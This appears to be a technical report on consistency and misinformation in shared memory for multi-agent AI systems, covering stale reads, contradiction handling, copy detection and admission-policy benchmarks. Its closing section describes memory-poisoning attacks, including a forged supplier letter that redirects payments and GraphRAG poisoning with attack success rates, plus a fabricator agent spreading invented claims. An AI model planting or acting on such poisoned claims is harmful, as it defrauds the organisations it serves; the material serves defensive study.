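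A stale read does not always violate serializability. Yang and colleagues count it as a breach of both properties, and it is one in their main example, where an agent writes code that calls a function another agent has meanwhile renamed, and the program breaks. But when Toronto released order 311 under the old approval limit, the outcome was the same as if the order had gone out before the limit changed, which serializability allows. Only strict serializability, which also requires the sequence of operations to match real time, rules out this outcome.

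Agents are more exposed to these faults than ordinary programs because they take longer between reading and acting. Suppose a decision depends on 20 claims, each of which changes at random about once an hour. The chance that at least one changes is about 0.006% during a 10-millisecond database transaction and 1 − e^(−20 · 2/60), or 49%, during a two-minute reasoning step.

It is uncertain how many real failures have this cause. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system, CAID, in which agents that worked in isolated copies and merged their work afterwards scored 63.3%, a single agent scored 57.2%, and agents in a shared workspace scored 55.5%. This is fairly direct evidence that isolation matters. Yang and colleagues also attribute inter-agent misalignment, which has a rate of 36.9% in a catalogue of multi-agent failures, to concurrency. This evidence is weaker, because agents can misunderstand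 each other without any simultaneous writes.

### Why one contradiction can imply anything

An agent may find contradictory claims in a store even if the store is up to date and the agent reads it in a single instant. In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction, including sentences about unrelated subjects. Suppose the store holds approval limits of both 5,000 and 7,500 euros for the same policy, and a rule says that a policy has only one limit. An agent reasoning classically could then derive "Norvik is owed a million euros".

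1. A holds, because the store contains it.
2. Therefore "A or B" holds, because one true part is enough to make an "or" sentence true.
3. A is false, because the limit is 7,500 and there is only one.
4. Therefore B holds, because "A or B" is true and A is false.

In classical logic, a contradictory set of claims implies every sentence, which logicians call explosion. Lembo, Lenzerini and colleagues explain why in *Inconsistency-tolerant Semantics for Description Logics*. A set of claims implies a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible situation that fits the claims. No situation fits a contradictory set, so there is none in which the claims hold and the sentence is false.

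In practice, the danger arises only when a program applies logical rules to the store. A plain graph query that follows links would return two limits and no debt to Norvik. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) points out that no general algorithm finds every contradiction, so removing the known ones doesn't guarantee that a store with a reasoning program is safe. It recommends using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Some of these logics add a truth value for sentences that the store both supports and denies, so the contradiction doesn't affect unrelated conclusions.

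### Reasoning from repairs

Another approach keeps classical logic but applies it only to consistent parts of the store. Lembo and colleagues separate the general rules T, which they assume are sound, from the claims C about particular things. A repair is a subset R of C that is consistent with T, but would contradict T if any other claim from C were added. Different repairs may contain different numbers of claims.

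Suppose the purchasing store contains both limits and three orders under the policy: order 310 for 3,000 euros, order 311 for 7,000 and order 312 for 9,000. The rules say that a policy has one limit, that an order above the limit needs a signature, and that any other order can go out unsigned. There is one conflict, between the limits, and it gives two repairs:

- R₁ contains the limit of 5,000 and all the claims about orders.
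- R₂ contains the limit of 7,500 and all the claims about orders.

A system can use these repairs to answer questions in three ways. AR semantics accepts an answer if it follows from every repair. (AR stands for "ABox repair", and the ABox is the set of claims.) IAR semantics accepts an answer if it follows from the intersection of the repairs, which in this example contains the orders but no limit. Brave semantics accepts an answer if it follows from at least one repair.

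| Statement | R₁ | R₂ | IAR | AR | Brave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 311 is for 7,000 euros | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The policy has a limit | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The limit is 5,000 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| The limit is 7,500 | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Order 310 can go out unsigned | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Order 311 needs a signature | yes | no | no | no | yes |
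| Order 311 can go out unsigned | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Order 312 needs a signature | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

A "no" here means that the method doesn't accept the statement, not that the statement is false. Every IAR answer is also an AR answer, and every AR answer is also a brave one, as *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) sets out. AR is the most useful of the three for purchasing because it leaves only order 311 open, while IAR settles none of the three orders. Brave semantics accepts both that order 311 needs a signature and that it doesn't, so it suits listing possibilities better than approving payments.

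AR can take a lot of computation. Twenty separate conflicts, each between two claims, produce 2²⁰ repairs, more than a million. The survey *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) reports that deciding AR answers is coNP-complete even for very simple rule languages, which means that no known method is fast in every case. IAR avoids listing the repairs, because a program can drop every claim in a minimal conflict and query the rest. Some systems combine the methods by accepting all IAR answers, discarding anything that isn't a brave answer, and running a slower logical test only on the remaining candidates. In experiments the survey reviews, this was feasible, partly because many AR answers are also IAR answers.

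If the company trusts the handbook more than a circulating memo, it can give the handbook's claims more weight and reason only from the repair with the highest total weight. That would settle order 311, but the answer would depend on how accurate the weights are.

#### When agents save their conclusions

AR answers also depend on which conclusions someone has already stored. In an example from Lembo and colleagues, a store lists Felipe as both a driver and a mechanic, which its rules forbid, and records that he drives a Ferrari. The rules also state that only drivers drive and that whatever they drive is a car. The repair that keeps Felipe as a mechanic must drop the claim that he drives the Ferrari, so "the Ferrari is a car" isn't an AR answer. If someone stores that conclusion as a separate claim, it conflicts with nothing, belongs to both repairs and becomes an AR answer.

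This matters more for agents than for a hand-built database because agents constantly save conclusions. If an agent works from the limit of 5,000 and stores "order 311 needs a signature", that claim stays in both repairs unless a rule states that an order can't both need a signature and go without one. The disputed conclusion is then accepted without new evidence. Lembo and colleagues also define a closed version of AR that gives the same answers whether or not the conclusion has been stored. In their example, this version accepts the conclusion either way. That is reasonable for the Ferrari but would be worse for order 311, because the disputed claim would be accepted even if no agent had stored it.

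All these methods depend on rules that expose the conflict and on names that match. Nentidis and colleagues describe a fast detector that examines each individual's claims separately. It can miss a contradiction when the evidence is split between "Bob" and "Bobby", even if the store records that both names refer to the same person.

### What a language model sees instead

A language model receives a few retrieved claims, often chosen by similarity, and generates its answer from them without computing repairs. If the search returns only the claim that the limit is 7,500, the agent releases order 311 unsigned, and nothing in its context suggests a dispute. If the search returns both limits, the model may notice the conflict or may just use one of them. A contradiction therefore doesn't make the agent believe everything, but more often probably leads to an ordinary-looking answer based on whichever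 side the agent read.

In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (November 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how often agents miss conflicts in this way. They took 11 tasks from a legal benchmark in which agents review a collection of company documents and write a report on the risks. In each collection, they changed recurring numbers in some places but not others, so a company's annual revenue, for example, might differ between two folders. They planted 73 such conflicts, five to seven per task, and gave the agents the ordinary instructions, with no hint to look for conflicts.

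The agents worked under three arrangements. With no delegation, one agent read the documents and wrote the report. With optional delegation, a lead agent could read documents and create workers to help. With required delegation, workers each read an assigned part of the documents, and the lead saw only what they passed on. Three models each ran every arrangement twice at similar cost, which gave 438 chances to find a conflict under each arrangement. Another model graded the reports, and a conflict counted as detected only if the report pointed out the discrepancy and treated the two figures accurately.

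| Share of the 438 cases in which | No delegation | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agents together read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| the lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| the final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| the report detected the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, agents found more of the evidence but detected fewer of the conflicts. Most of the drop in detection occurred when workers reported to the lead. Workers collectively read both conflicting figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 (35.2%). A worker who sees only one revenue figure has no reason to suspect it and may leave it out of a summary.

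Zhang and colleagues then grouped the 301 cases by who had read the figures and compared each group with the single agent's results on the same conflicts.

| Who read the two figures under required delegation | Cases | Detection, required delegation | Detection, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same worker | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

Delegation improved detection when one worker read both figures, but nearly halved it when the figures were split between workers. If anything, the comparison favours delegation, because the workers had between them read both figures in all these cases and the single agent may not have. The lead missed conflicts even when neither figure was omitted. In the 35 cases where it received the two figures from different contributors, it detected only 17.1% of the conflicts, compared with 72.2% when one contributor supplied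 both.

The overall fall from 16.2% to 13.2% is less certain than the difference between the two groups. It amounts to 13 cases out of 438, and the same conflicts recur across models and runs. The change also varied by model. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points for both GPT models but rose by two for Claude Haiku 5.5, which had read both figures in only 21.2% of cases when working alone. Optional delegation did best for all three models, but for different reasons. Haiku created workers in every run. The two GPT models did so in fewer than half, and their workers reported both figures in only one case out of 146 for each model, so the 24.2% is weak evidence about the value of workers for those models.

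The single agent read both figures in 220 cases but detected at most 71 of the conflicts, so having both claims in one context is far from enough to ensure that an agent notices the contradiction.

The study tests handoffs between agents reading fixed documents, not replicated databases with late updates or merged copies. It also covers only numerical conflicts, and required delegation combined three changes: compulsory workers, separate reading assignments and a lead barred from the documents. Still, agents that divide up the reading of a fully converged store could lose a contradiction in the same way. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting agents' reading overlap and letting the lead inspect sources. A shared store that links conflicting claims, as MELD does, could also return both whenever a search finds one, though the study didn't test this.

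### Session guarantees

Session guarantees rule out some faulty views without making all replicas agree before every write. They cover one agent's sequence of reads and writes (a session), even if the agent moves between replicas.

| Guarantee | What it requires | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | reads include the session's own earlier writes | an agent sets the limit to 5,000, then reads 10,000 |
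| Monotonic reads | later reads include every write that earlier reads reflected | a limit changes from 10,000 to 5,000 and back again |
| Writes follow reads | replicas apply a write only after the writes its author had read | a correction appears before the quote it corrects |
| Monotonic writes | replicas apply a session's writes in order | an agent's first draft replaces its second |

To enforce these guarantees, each replica numbers the writes it accepts, and each session keeps a list of the highest number it depends on from each replica. Suppose an agent has seen writes up to number 12 from the Lisbon replica and up to 8 from the Toronto replica. A replica that holds Lisbon's writes up to 11 and Toronto's up to 9 isn't recent enough because it lacks Lisbon's write 12, so the agent has to wait or try another replica. If the agent delegates part of the task, it should pass the list on,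 or the worker may read from a replica that lacks the update that prompted the task.

The lists take up little space, so the main drawback is lost availability. An agent that writes in Lisbon and then loses its connection to Lisbon can't read its own write from Toronto. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* explains that no system can promise read your writes in that situation and still answer every request. A system can keep monotonic reads during a partition if its replicas return only writes that all of them hold, but then every reader is as far behind as the slowest replica. Writes follow reads can delay good information, since a correction stays hidden until the quote arrives. StateFuse's retraction by content, described earlier, avoids that wait.

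Session guarantees wouldn't have helped the purchasing agent in Toronto, which had never seen the new limit.

### Snapshots and bounded staleness

A snapshot gives the reader every claim as it stood at one moment, which prevents mixed totals like the 19,000 euros. Databases usually provide snapshots by keeping several versions of each item, so readers see a fixed version while writers create new ones, and neither has to wait. The old versions take up storage, and the agent's view gets older as it works. The embedding index also needs to match the snapshot, because a lagging index may lead the agent to claims from another moment. Yang and colleagues add that a version is hard to define outside a database, for instance on a supplier's website.

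Snapshots don't prevent write skew. Both agents in the budget example could have read the same perfectly consistent snapshot showing 9,000 euros.

Bounded staleness limits how old a value may be when an agent reads it. With a bound of one minute, a replica that hasn't confirmed in the last minute that it is up to date must contact the others or refuse to answer. If a network partition cuts it off for longer than that, it has to refuse. The bound covers only the read, so an agent that then reasons for five minutes may act on a value that is six minutes out of date.

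### Locking, checking and notifying

To prevent write skew, the system has to coordinate the decisions themselves. With locking, an agent reserves the relevant claims before it starts, and other agents wait. With optimistic concurrency control, all agents proceed, and the system checks at the end whether anything an agent read has changed. If so, that agent starts again.

Both are costly when each attempt takes minutes. Suppose ten agents each need two minutes of reasoning about the same budget.

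| Method | Time to finish if all ten conflict | Reasoning runs if all ten conflict | Time to finish if none conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the budget | 20 minutes | 10 | 20 minutes |
| Checking at the end | 20 minutes | 55 | 2 minutes |

When ten agents make decisions that all affect one another and check for conflicts only at the end, one agent succeeds in each round and the rest must retry, for a total of 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 runs. When their decisions are independent, locking the whole budget makes the agents wait unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general, and that the choice depends on how often agents conflict and how wasteful waiting is compared with retrying.

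*CoAgent* proposes letting agents run without waiting and notifying an agent when a claim it may have relied on changes. The agent judges whether the change matters and revises only the affected steps. Compared with running the agents one at a time on ten workloads with frequent conflicts, this was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and stayed within 5% on correctness. It guarantees serializability only if agents judge the notifications correctly, and an inexpensive model misjudged whether a notification was relevant in 5% of trials. That error rate may be tolerable for editing a document, but it is high for payments.

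### Which decisions can use old knowledge

Yang and colleagues argue that the right level of protection depends on the task. Agents that edit the same code may need full serializability, while agents in a debate can work with much less because each develops its own arguments. They also warn that some actions, such as sending an email or calling an outside service, can't be rolled back. An agent should therefore consider how much harm a stale value could do and whether anyone can reverse the result.

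| Decision | Suitable protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a purchase request | none, or session guarantees | someone can correct the draft |
| Compare suppliers' prices | bounded staleness | a slightly old price does little harm before an order |
| Add up last quarter's spending | a snapshot | the figures must come from one moment, but not the latest |
| Hold an order because a supplier is blocked | none | a mistaken hold costs only a delay |
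| Release an order or pay an invoice | coordination just before acting | the company may not get the goods cancelled or the money back |

Coordination need not cover the whole reasoning process. The purchasing agent could handle order 311 as follows:

1. It prepares the order from a snapshot and notes which versions of the policy and budget claims it used.
2. Before contacting the supplier, it asks the replica responsible for those claims to check that they haven't changed and to reserve 7,000 euros, both in a single transaction.
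3. If a claim has changed, the agent reads it again and reconsiders. If it can't reach that replica, the order waits.
4. Once it has the reservation, the agent sends the order under a unique number, so that the supplier can ignore a duplicate if the agent crashes and tries again.

The lock in the second step lasts milliseconds instead of minutes. A second agent that wants to spend 6,000 will find only 2,000 left. Comparing versions isn't enough if the store already held two limits when the agent began, because both may be unchanged. The responsible replica should therefore look up every current limit, including any the agent never retrieved, and release the order only if they all lead to the same decision.

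## How false claims spread among honest agents

The final check on order 311 catches a limit that has changed since the agent read it or that conflicts with another current limit. It misses a limit that was wrong from the start if no other claim contradicts it. Such a mistake can spread without an attacker, because agents read the claim, use it in their own work and write the results back to the store.

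### From one misreading to three claims

In an earlier example, the finance agent misread the new handbook and recorded an approval limit of 50,000 euros. Suppose the correct figure is 5,000, and two other agents build on the mistake.

| Day | Agent | What it read | What it writes | Source it cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | finance agent | handbook | "The approval limit is 50,000 euros" | handbook |
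| Tuesday | purchasing agent | Monday's claim | "Orders up to 50,000 euros go out unsigned" | its own purchasing checklist |
| Wednesday | directory agent | Tuesday's claim | "New staff can spend 50,000 euros without a signature" | its own guide for new staff |

Each claim has to pass admission, the decision to let it into the shared store. All three satisfy a rule that every claim must name a source. A merging procedure might recognise the second claim as a paraphrase of the first, but the third is about new staff and could easily enter as a separate claim. If the finance agent checks its work on Thursday by searching the store, it finds two colleagues that agree with it, even though only one of the three agents opened the handbook.

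*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this process cascade misinformation. According to the paper, small errors become shared ones because agents treat each other's output as a premise, store it unchecked and take repetition as support. This explanation combines two ideas that need separate tests. The first is that agents who read a false claim will act on it, and the second is that restating the claim makes it spread further than the original would have alone.

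### Why copies are not evidence

Suppose that before anyone reports, a limit of 50,000 is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that an agent reading the handbook is four times as likely to report 50,000 when that is the real limit as when it isn't. Each independent report of 50,000 then multiplies the odds by four.

| Reports of 50,000 | Odds that it is right | Probability |
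|---|---|---|
| One agent reads the handbook | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Three agents read it separately | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 | 0.985 |
| One agent reads it and two copy the first | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

An agent that copies the figure 50,000 would repeat it whether or not it was right, so its report doesn't change the odds that the figure is correct. Anyone who mistakes the copies for independent reports will expect one error in 65, when the real rate is one in five.

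Agents may also copy most of the time and check occasionally. Suppose the limit is either 5,000 or 50,000, and a copier repeats the first report with probability 0.8 and otherwise reads the handbook itself, correctly four times out of five. If the first report of 50,000 is right, the copier agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If that report is wrong, the copier still agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The copier's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that 50,000 is right by only 0.96 / 0.84, or 1.14, and two such copiers raise the probability from 0.80 to 0.84.

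Miscounting does the most harm when a correct claim arrives. Suppose a fourth agent reads the handbook correctly and reports 5,000. Counting each agent's report separately gives three against one, or odds of 16 to 1 for the wrong limit. But the three wrong reports all come from one reading of the handbook, so the count should be one against one, which is a good reason to check the handbook again.

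### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

A store often doesn't record who copied from whom. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how to infer this from the claims themselves, a method known as copy-aware truth discovery. In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Only source 1 is entirely correct, and sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, with some errors.

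| Researcher | True employer | Sources that have it right | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | 1, 3 and 4 | Berkeley (source 2), MS (source 5) |
| Dewitt | MSR | 1 and 2 | UWisc (sources 3, 4 and 5) |
| Bernstein | MSR | all five | none |
| Carey | UCI | 1 | AT&T (source 2), BEA (sources 3, 4 and 5) |
| Halevy | Google | 1 and 2 | UW (sources 3, 4 and 5) |

A simple majority vote gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy because it in effect counts source 3 three times. Shared mistakes are a clue that sources are not independent, since a question has one true answer but many false ones. Two careful sources will often agree on the truth, but they will rarely make the same mistake by chance.

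To make this precise, let k_t be the number of true values that two sources share, k_f the number of false values they share, and k_d the number of items on which they differ. Let ε be the chance that an independent value is wrong, n the number of possible wrong values for each item, c the chance that a copier copied a given value, and α the prior probability that one of the two sources copies from the other. Rearranged as odds, the formula of Dong and colleagues is

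odds of copying = α/(1 − α) · (1 + cε/(1 − ε))^k_t · (1 − c + cn/ε)^k_f · (1 − c)^k_d.

With ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 10, each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value by 40.2, and each difference by 0.2. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and differ on two, which multiplies the odds by about 0.07. Sources 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones, which multiplies the odds by more than 90,000.

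Estimating who copies requires knowing which values are true, which is also what the method is meant to determine. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating who copies and choosing the best-supported values, until the chosen values stop changing. It has to account for copying starting in the first round, because otherwise the copied values win the first vote and the copiers then appear to share only true values.

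A suspected copier still gets part of a vote, because it may have found some values itself. If three sources give the same value, each pair has a 0.4 chance of being linked by copying, and c is 0.8, the sources count for 1, 0.68 and 0.46 votes, a total of 2.14. An exact calculation gives 2.08. In the example, discounting copies corrects the employers of Dewitt and Halevy. The algorithm gets Carey's employer right only when it also gives more weight to sources that have proved accurate.

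Copy detection can now handle large collections, since the algorithms in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) process thousands of sources in seconds. It is harder to use in agent stores because it needs many overlapping items for each pair of sources, and agents with separate jobs may overlap on only a few. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method also fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes. The good source's occasional errors can then spread through copies that still look independent.

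Agents can also share mistakes without copying each other. Two agents that run the same language model may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and the formula would probably misclassify this as copying. Discounting their agreement would still be sensible, since the second reading adds little evidence.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested how admission rules affect a team of agents as it works. In the live half of their Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents work for six rounds. Each round, an agent reads the shared store and any documents assigned to it, then proposes claims. An admission policy determines which proposals enter the store, where every agent can read them from the next round. At the end, a separate agent called the consumer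 answers a question using only the store.

All the content is fictional, so the models can't already know the answers. The researchers fixed in advance which documents copy others. They ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the four. It gives correct answers as a share of the runs in which a true answer existed.

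| Policy | What it admits | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32–0.47 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Majority vote | claims with at least one supporting source and no visible contradiction | 0.11–1.00 | 0.10–0.96 | 0.34–0.45 | 0.62–0.77 |
| Model as judge | whatever a language model approves | 0.33–1.00 | 0.32–1.00 | 0.19–0.45 | 0.40–0.78 |
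| Source-type gate | recent, uncontradicted claims from authoritative types of document | 0.12–0.16 | 0.13–0.48 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Three rules that discount copies | mainly claims with two sources that don't look like copies | 0.12–0.33 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.11–0.18 | 0.13–0.17 |

An eighth policy admitted nothing, so the consumer never answered. One of the three copy-discounting rules, the method of Dong and colleagues, produced the same decisions as a simple duplicate filter on the three open models.

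The share of claims a policy refuses can be a poor measure of how well it works. With Llama, majority voting refused 89% of false claims, but the consumer gave false answers almost as often as under a policy that admitted everything (0.45 against 0.47). Most of the refused claims were restatements, and one admitted version of a claim was enough to mislead the consumer.

The rules that discounted copies kept out many false claims but an even larger share of true ones, and the consumer answered correctly in at most 17% of cases. Most facts in a company have only one source (the approval limit, for example, appears in one handbook), so a rule that requires two independent sources excludes them.

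Only the source-type gate kept false answers low while still leaving the consumer useful information. It relied on labels that distinguish, for example, a "register document" from "web text". In scenarios with no document of an authoritative type, it admitted nothing and the consumer answered no questions correctly. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as a register document, false answers rose from zero to 70%.

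#### What readers do with a false claim

When the store held one false claim and no true one on the subject, the consumer repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases across 553 questions, depending on the model. This shows that a reader with no other source won't filter out a false claim that nothing in the store contradicts. The instructions explain much of the result, because they described the store's contents as "vetted beliefs" and told the consumer to use nothing else, so the figure doesn't measure how gullible the models are in general.

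The consumer did considerably better when a true claim appeared alongside the false one, giving only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and both answers in another 46. Counting both kinds of response, the false value appeared in 60% of answers from Qwen but 16% from Claude. The protection was weaker when three or more false claims appeared beside a single true one. The consumer then gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, though there were only 24 such cases. All the cases with a competing true claim came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative document later confirmed the truth, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

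#### Copies of true and false claims

Li and colleagues also gave one agent two documents in the same round and varied how the documents were related and whether the claim was true. They included an oracle policy with exact information about which documents were copies, which no real policy could have. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy admitted the claim, first when it was false and then when it was true.

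| Policy | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Independent second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Duplicate filter | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Source-type gate | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| Perfect copy detection | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

Rewording got most false copies past the duplicate filter. Perfect copy detection fixed that, but it rejected true copies as well as false ones and admitted nearly every falsehood that two independent sources supported. Some of these results come from only two of the four models, with ten runs each, but the pattern follows from the odds. Identifying copies shows how much independent evidence there is, and a single report in the earlier example still has a 0.80 chance of being right. Someone has to decide separately whether that is high enough, and the answer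 should differ between a canteen menu and an approval limit.

#### Two published systems

Mem0, a memory system already in use, checks for duplicates whenever an agent writes. Li and colleagues let it manage the store with no other restriction. It merged between 5% and 86% of admitted claims into existing ones, but its stores still held a false claim in 50 to 62% of runs, compared with 50 to 63% for the ordinary store. False answers were also about as frequent as with the ordinary store, at 32 to 51%. Mem0 had mostly merged false claims into existing false claims.

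The researchers also tested the consistency check from A-MemGuard, a defence against poisoned memories. It missed most false claims because they agreed with the documents they cited. It blocked none with Qwen or Claude, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. With Claude, it also blocked about a third of the true claims.

The benchmark is also limited to false claims that agents report faithfully from false documents. The finance agent's figure of 50,000 came instead from a correct document, so comparing the claim with the handbook could have exposed the error.

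### Does the loop make things worse?

To test whether restatement leads to more restatement, Li and colleagues reran 60 configurations with the agents unable to read the shared store. The agents could still write to it, and the consumer could still read it. The policy admitted everything in both versions.

| | Claude, agents read the store | Claude, agents can't | Qwen, agents read the store | Qwen, agents can't |
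|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per run | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims proposed per run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False claims written, all runs | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Runs that ended with a false claim stored | 42% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| False answers by the consumer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

In this setting, nearly all the harm came from the original false documents, and the loop mainly added more text. With Claude, cutting the loop removed three quarters of what the agents wrote but only one false claim. With Qwen, it removed no false claims. False answers fell by four or five percentage points, which is two or three runs out of 60.

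The test leaves out the cases in which a loop seems most likely to matter. When a policy admits everything, extra support doesn't help a false claim, because the claim would have entered anyway. The danger in the purchasing example was that three agreeing claims would pass a rule that counts them, or outvote a correction. Li and colleagues say they haven't tested this. They also didn't run the comparison with Llama, whose agents restated claims far more than the others. When the policy admitted everything, Llama's agents proposed 735 false claims in 100 runs and Qwen's proposed 62, but about the same share of runs ended with a false claim in the store (63% for Llama and 62% for Qwen).

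In a second test, reported in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), five honest agents and one fabricator exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared collection of web pages for ten rounds. The experiment began with an attacker, since the fabricator promoted one of 540 invented claims, but the researchers also looked at what honest agents did without the fabricator. When asked directly, the ten models tested accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other.

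In the main design, an honest agent that accepted a claim published a supporting article that others could find. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents never published anything, so the claims could spread without these articles. Agents could still exchange messages in that version, however, so they could still repeat the claims to each other. In separate runs with two small models, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator halfway through and left its articles online. Five rounds later, acceptance was within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level. Keeping the fabricator active added at most 2.6 points.

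These results suggest that a false claim can last without amplification, as long as agents can still find the original and nothing contradicts it. None of the background pages that Yu and colleagues supplied mentioned the invented subjects, so agents had no competing evidence. When the researchers added articles refuting the claim after the fabricator had left, acceptance fell from 84.4% to 57.1%. A correction sent to every agent reduced it to 27.8%.

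Neither experiment removed the original false text, so it is unclear whether restatements would keep a claim spreading after someone corrected the original, as the purchasing checklist and the staff guide might here.

A store could guard against this by recording which claims an agent relied on, but agents report this unreliably. Li and colleagues told their agents to declare any shared claim they used in forming a new one. The agents running Qwen declared none in their 78 proposals, and the rate of declaration varied widely among other models. The store can log which claims an agent retrieved, but not which of them it used. A cautious rule would treat everything an agent had retrieved as a possible source of what it wrote next. A second reading of the handbook would then count as new evidence only if the agent opened the handbook before searching the store for the limit.

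### When a majority is well informed

Honest agents can also correct one another. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied debates with no attacker, in which some agents received a misleading passage as if it were ordinary background. They tested two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Misleading passages lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12.9 to 17.2%. When three agents debated for five turns and only one had the passage, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 10.3%.

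Part of this advantage is dilution, since only a third of the group was misinformed. A third of the single agent's loss would be 4.3 to 5.7%, which is within the range for the debates. But dilution doesn't explain all of it, because on the common-sense questions a group in which every agent had a misleading passage still lost less accuracy than a misinformed agent working alone.

Individual agents rarely changed their answers. Becker and colleagues studied groups of five agents and tracked the misinformed ones that began with a wrong answer. When the group had two well-informed agents, 8.0% of these misinformed agents ended with the right answer. When it had three, 20.5% did. Most stayed wrong even when the well-informed agents were a majority, so a group that votes can reach the right answer mainly because the misinformed agents are outvoted.

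The effect of voting also depended on the model. With Llama, accuracy under majority voting fell from 0.938 when no agent was misinformed to 0.857 when all five were. When the last speaker decided, accuracy hardly changed but never exceeded 0.758, so voting was still more accurate. GLM stayed accurate under both methods. The misinformation was often mild, and reviewers judged that only about three quarters of a sample of the passages conveyed the intended false fact. More convincing errors might do more harm.

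A debate ends with one answer, and the losing agents' beliefs are not kept. In a shared store, the claim of an agent that loses the vote can remain for the next reader unless someone retracts it. The store in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark let policies contest, demote or replace agents' claims in every round, but none of the tested policies did so, and all 1,695 false claims they admitted were still uncorrected at the end.

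## How attackers plant false claims in a shared graph

An attacker chooses which false claim to plant, while honest agents spread whichever ones happen to reach them. Suppose an attacker sends the purchasing agent a letter that appears to come from Norvik and gives a new bank account for payments. If the agent records the new account as a claim, with the letter as its source, other agents may send every later payment meant for Norvik to the attacker.

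### What an attacker can reach

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | How the false claim gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Member with write permission | claims in the graph | the attacker writes it directly |
| Member of a team that saves its past work | its own contributions | the system stores the team's discussion |
| Outsider | a document, web page or message | an agent reads it and records what it says |
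| Ordinary user | questions to an agent | the agent saves its own response for later use |

An outsider can use the forged letter without an account on the company's systems, because the agent writes the false claim to the graph. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes the general form of this attack, in which an agent receives corrupted input through its tools and saves it during normal work. The paper also points out that one earlier attack on agents' memories worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

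Attackers can also plant instructions for a model to follow, which is called prompt injection. A false claim works differently because an agent can follow its proper instructions, reason correctly and still make a mistake, such as paying the wrong account.

### One false relation in many chains of reasoning

In the purchasing graph, every order under the purchase policy depends on the same approval limit. An attacker who wants 200 orders to go out unsigned could forge a claim about each order or forge the one limit they share.

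In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on GraphRAG, a technique in which a language model builds a graph of the entities and relations in a set of documents, then retrieves parts of it to answer questions. Their attacker could add text to the documents but couldn't see the graph, so had to guess its relations from the target questions. In one example, how to detect the malware Stuxnet and how to stop it both depend on which technique Stuxnet uses, so a single false claim about the technique corrupts both answers.

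The researchers compared this with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that plants a separate false answer for each question. The table shows the share of questions the system answered wrongly when GPT-4o wrote the false texts.

| Questions | Separate answers, plain text search | Separate answers, GraphRAG | Shared relations, GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
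| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

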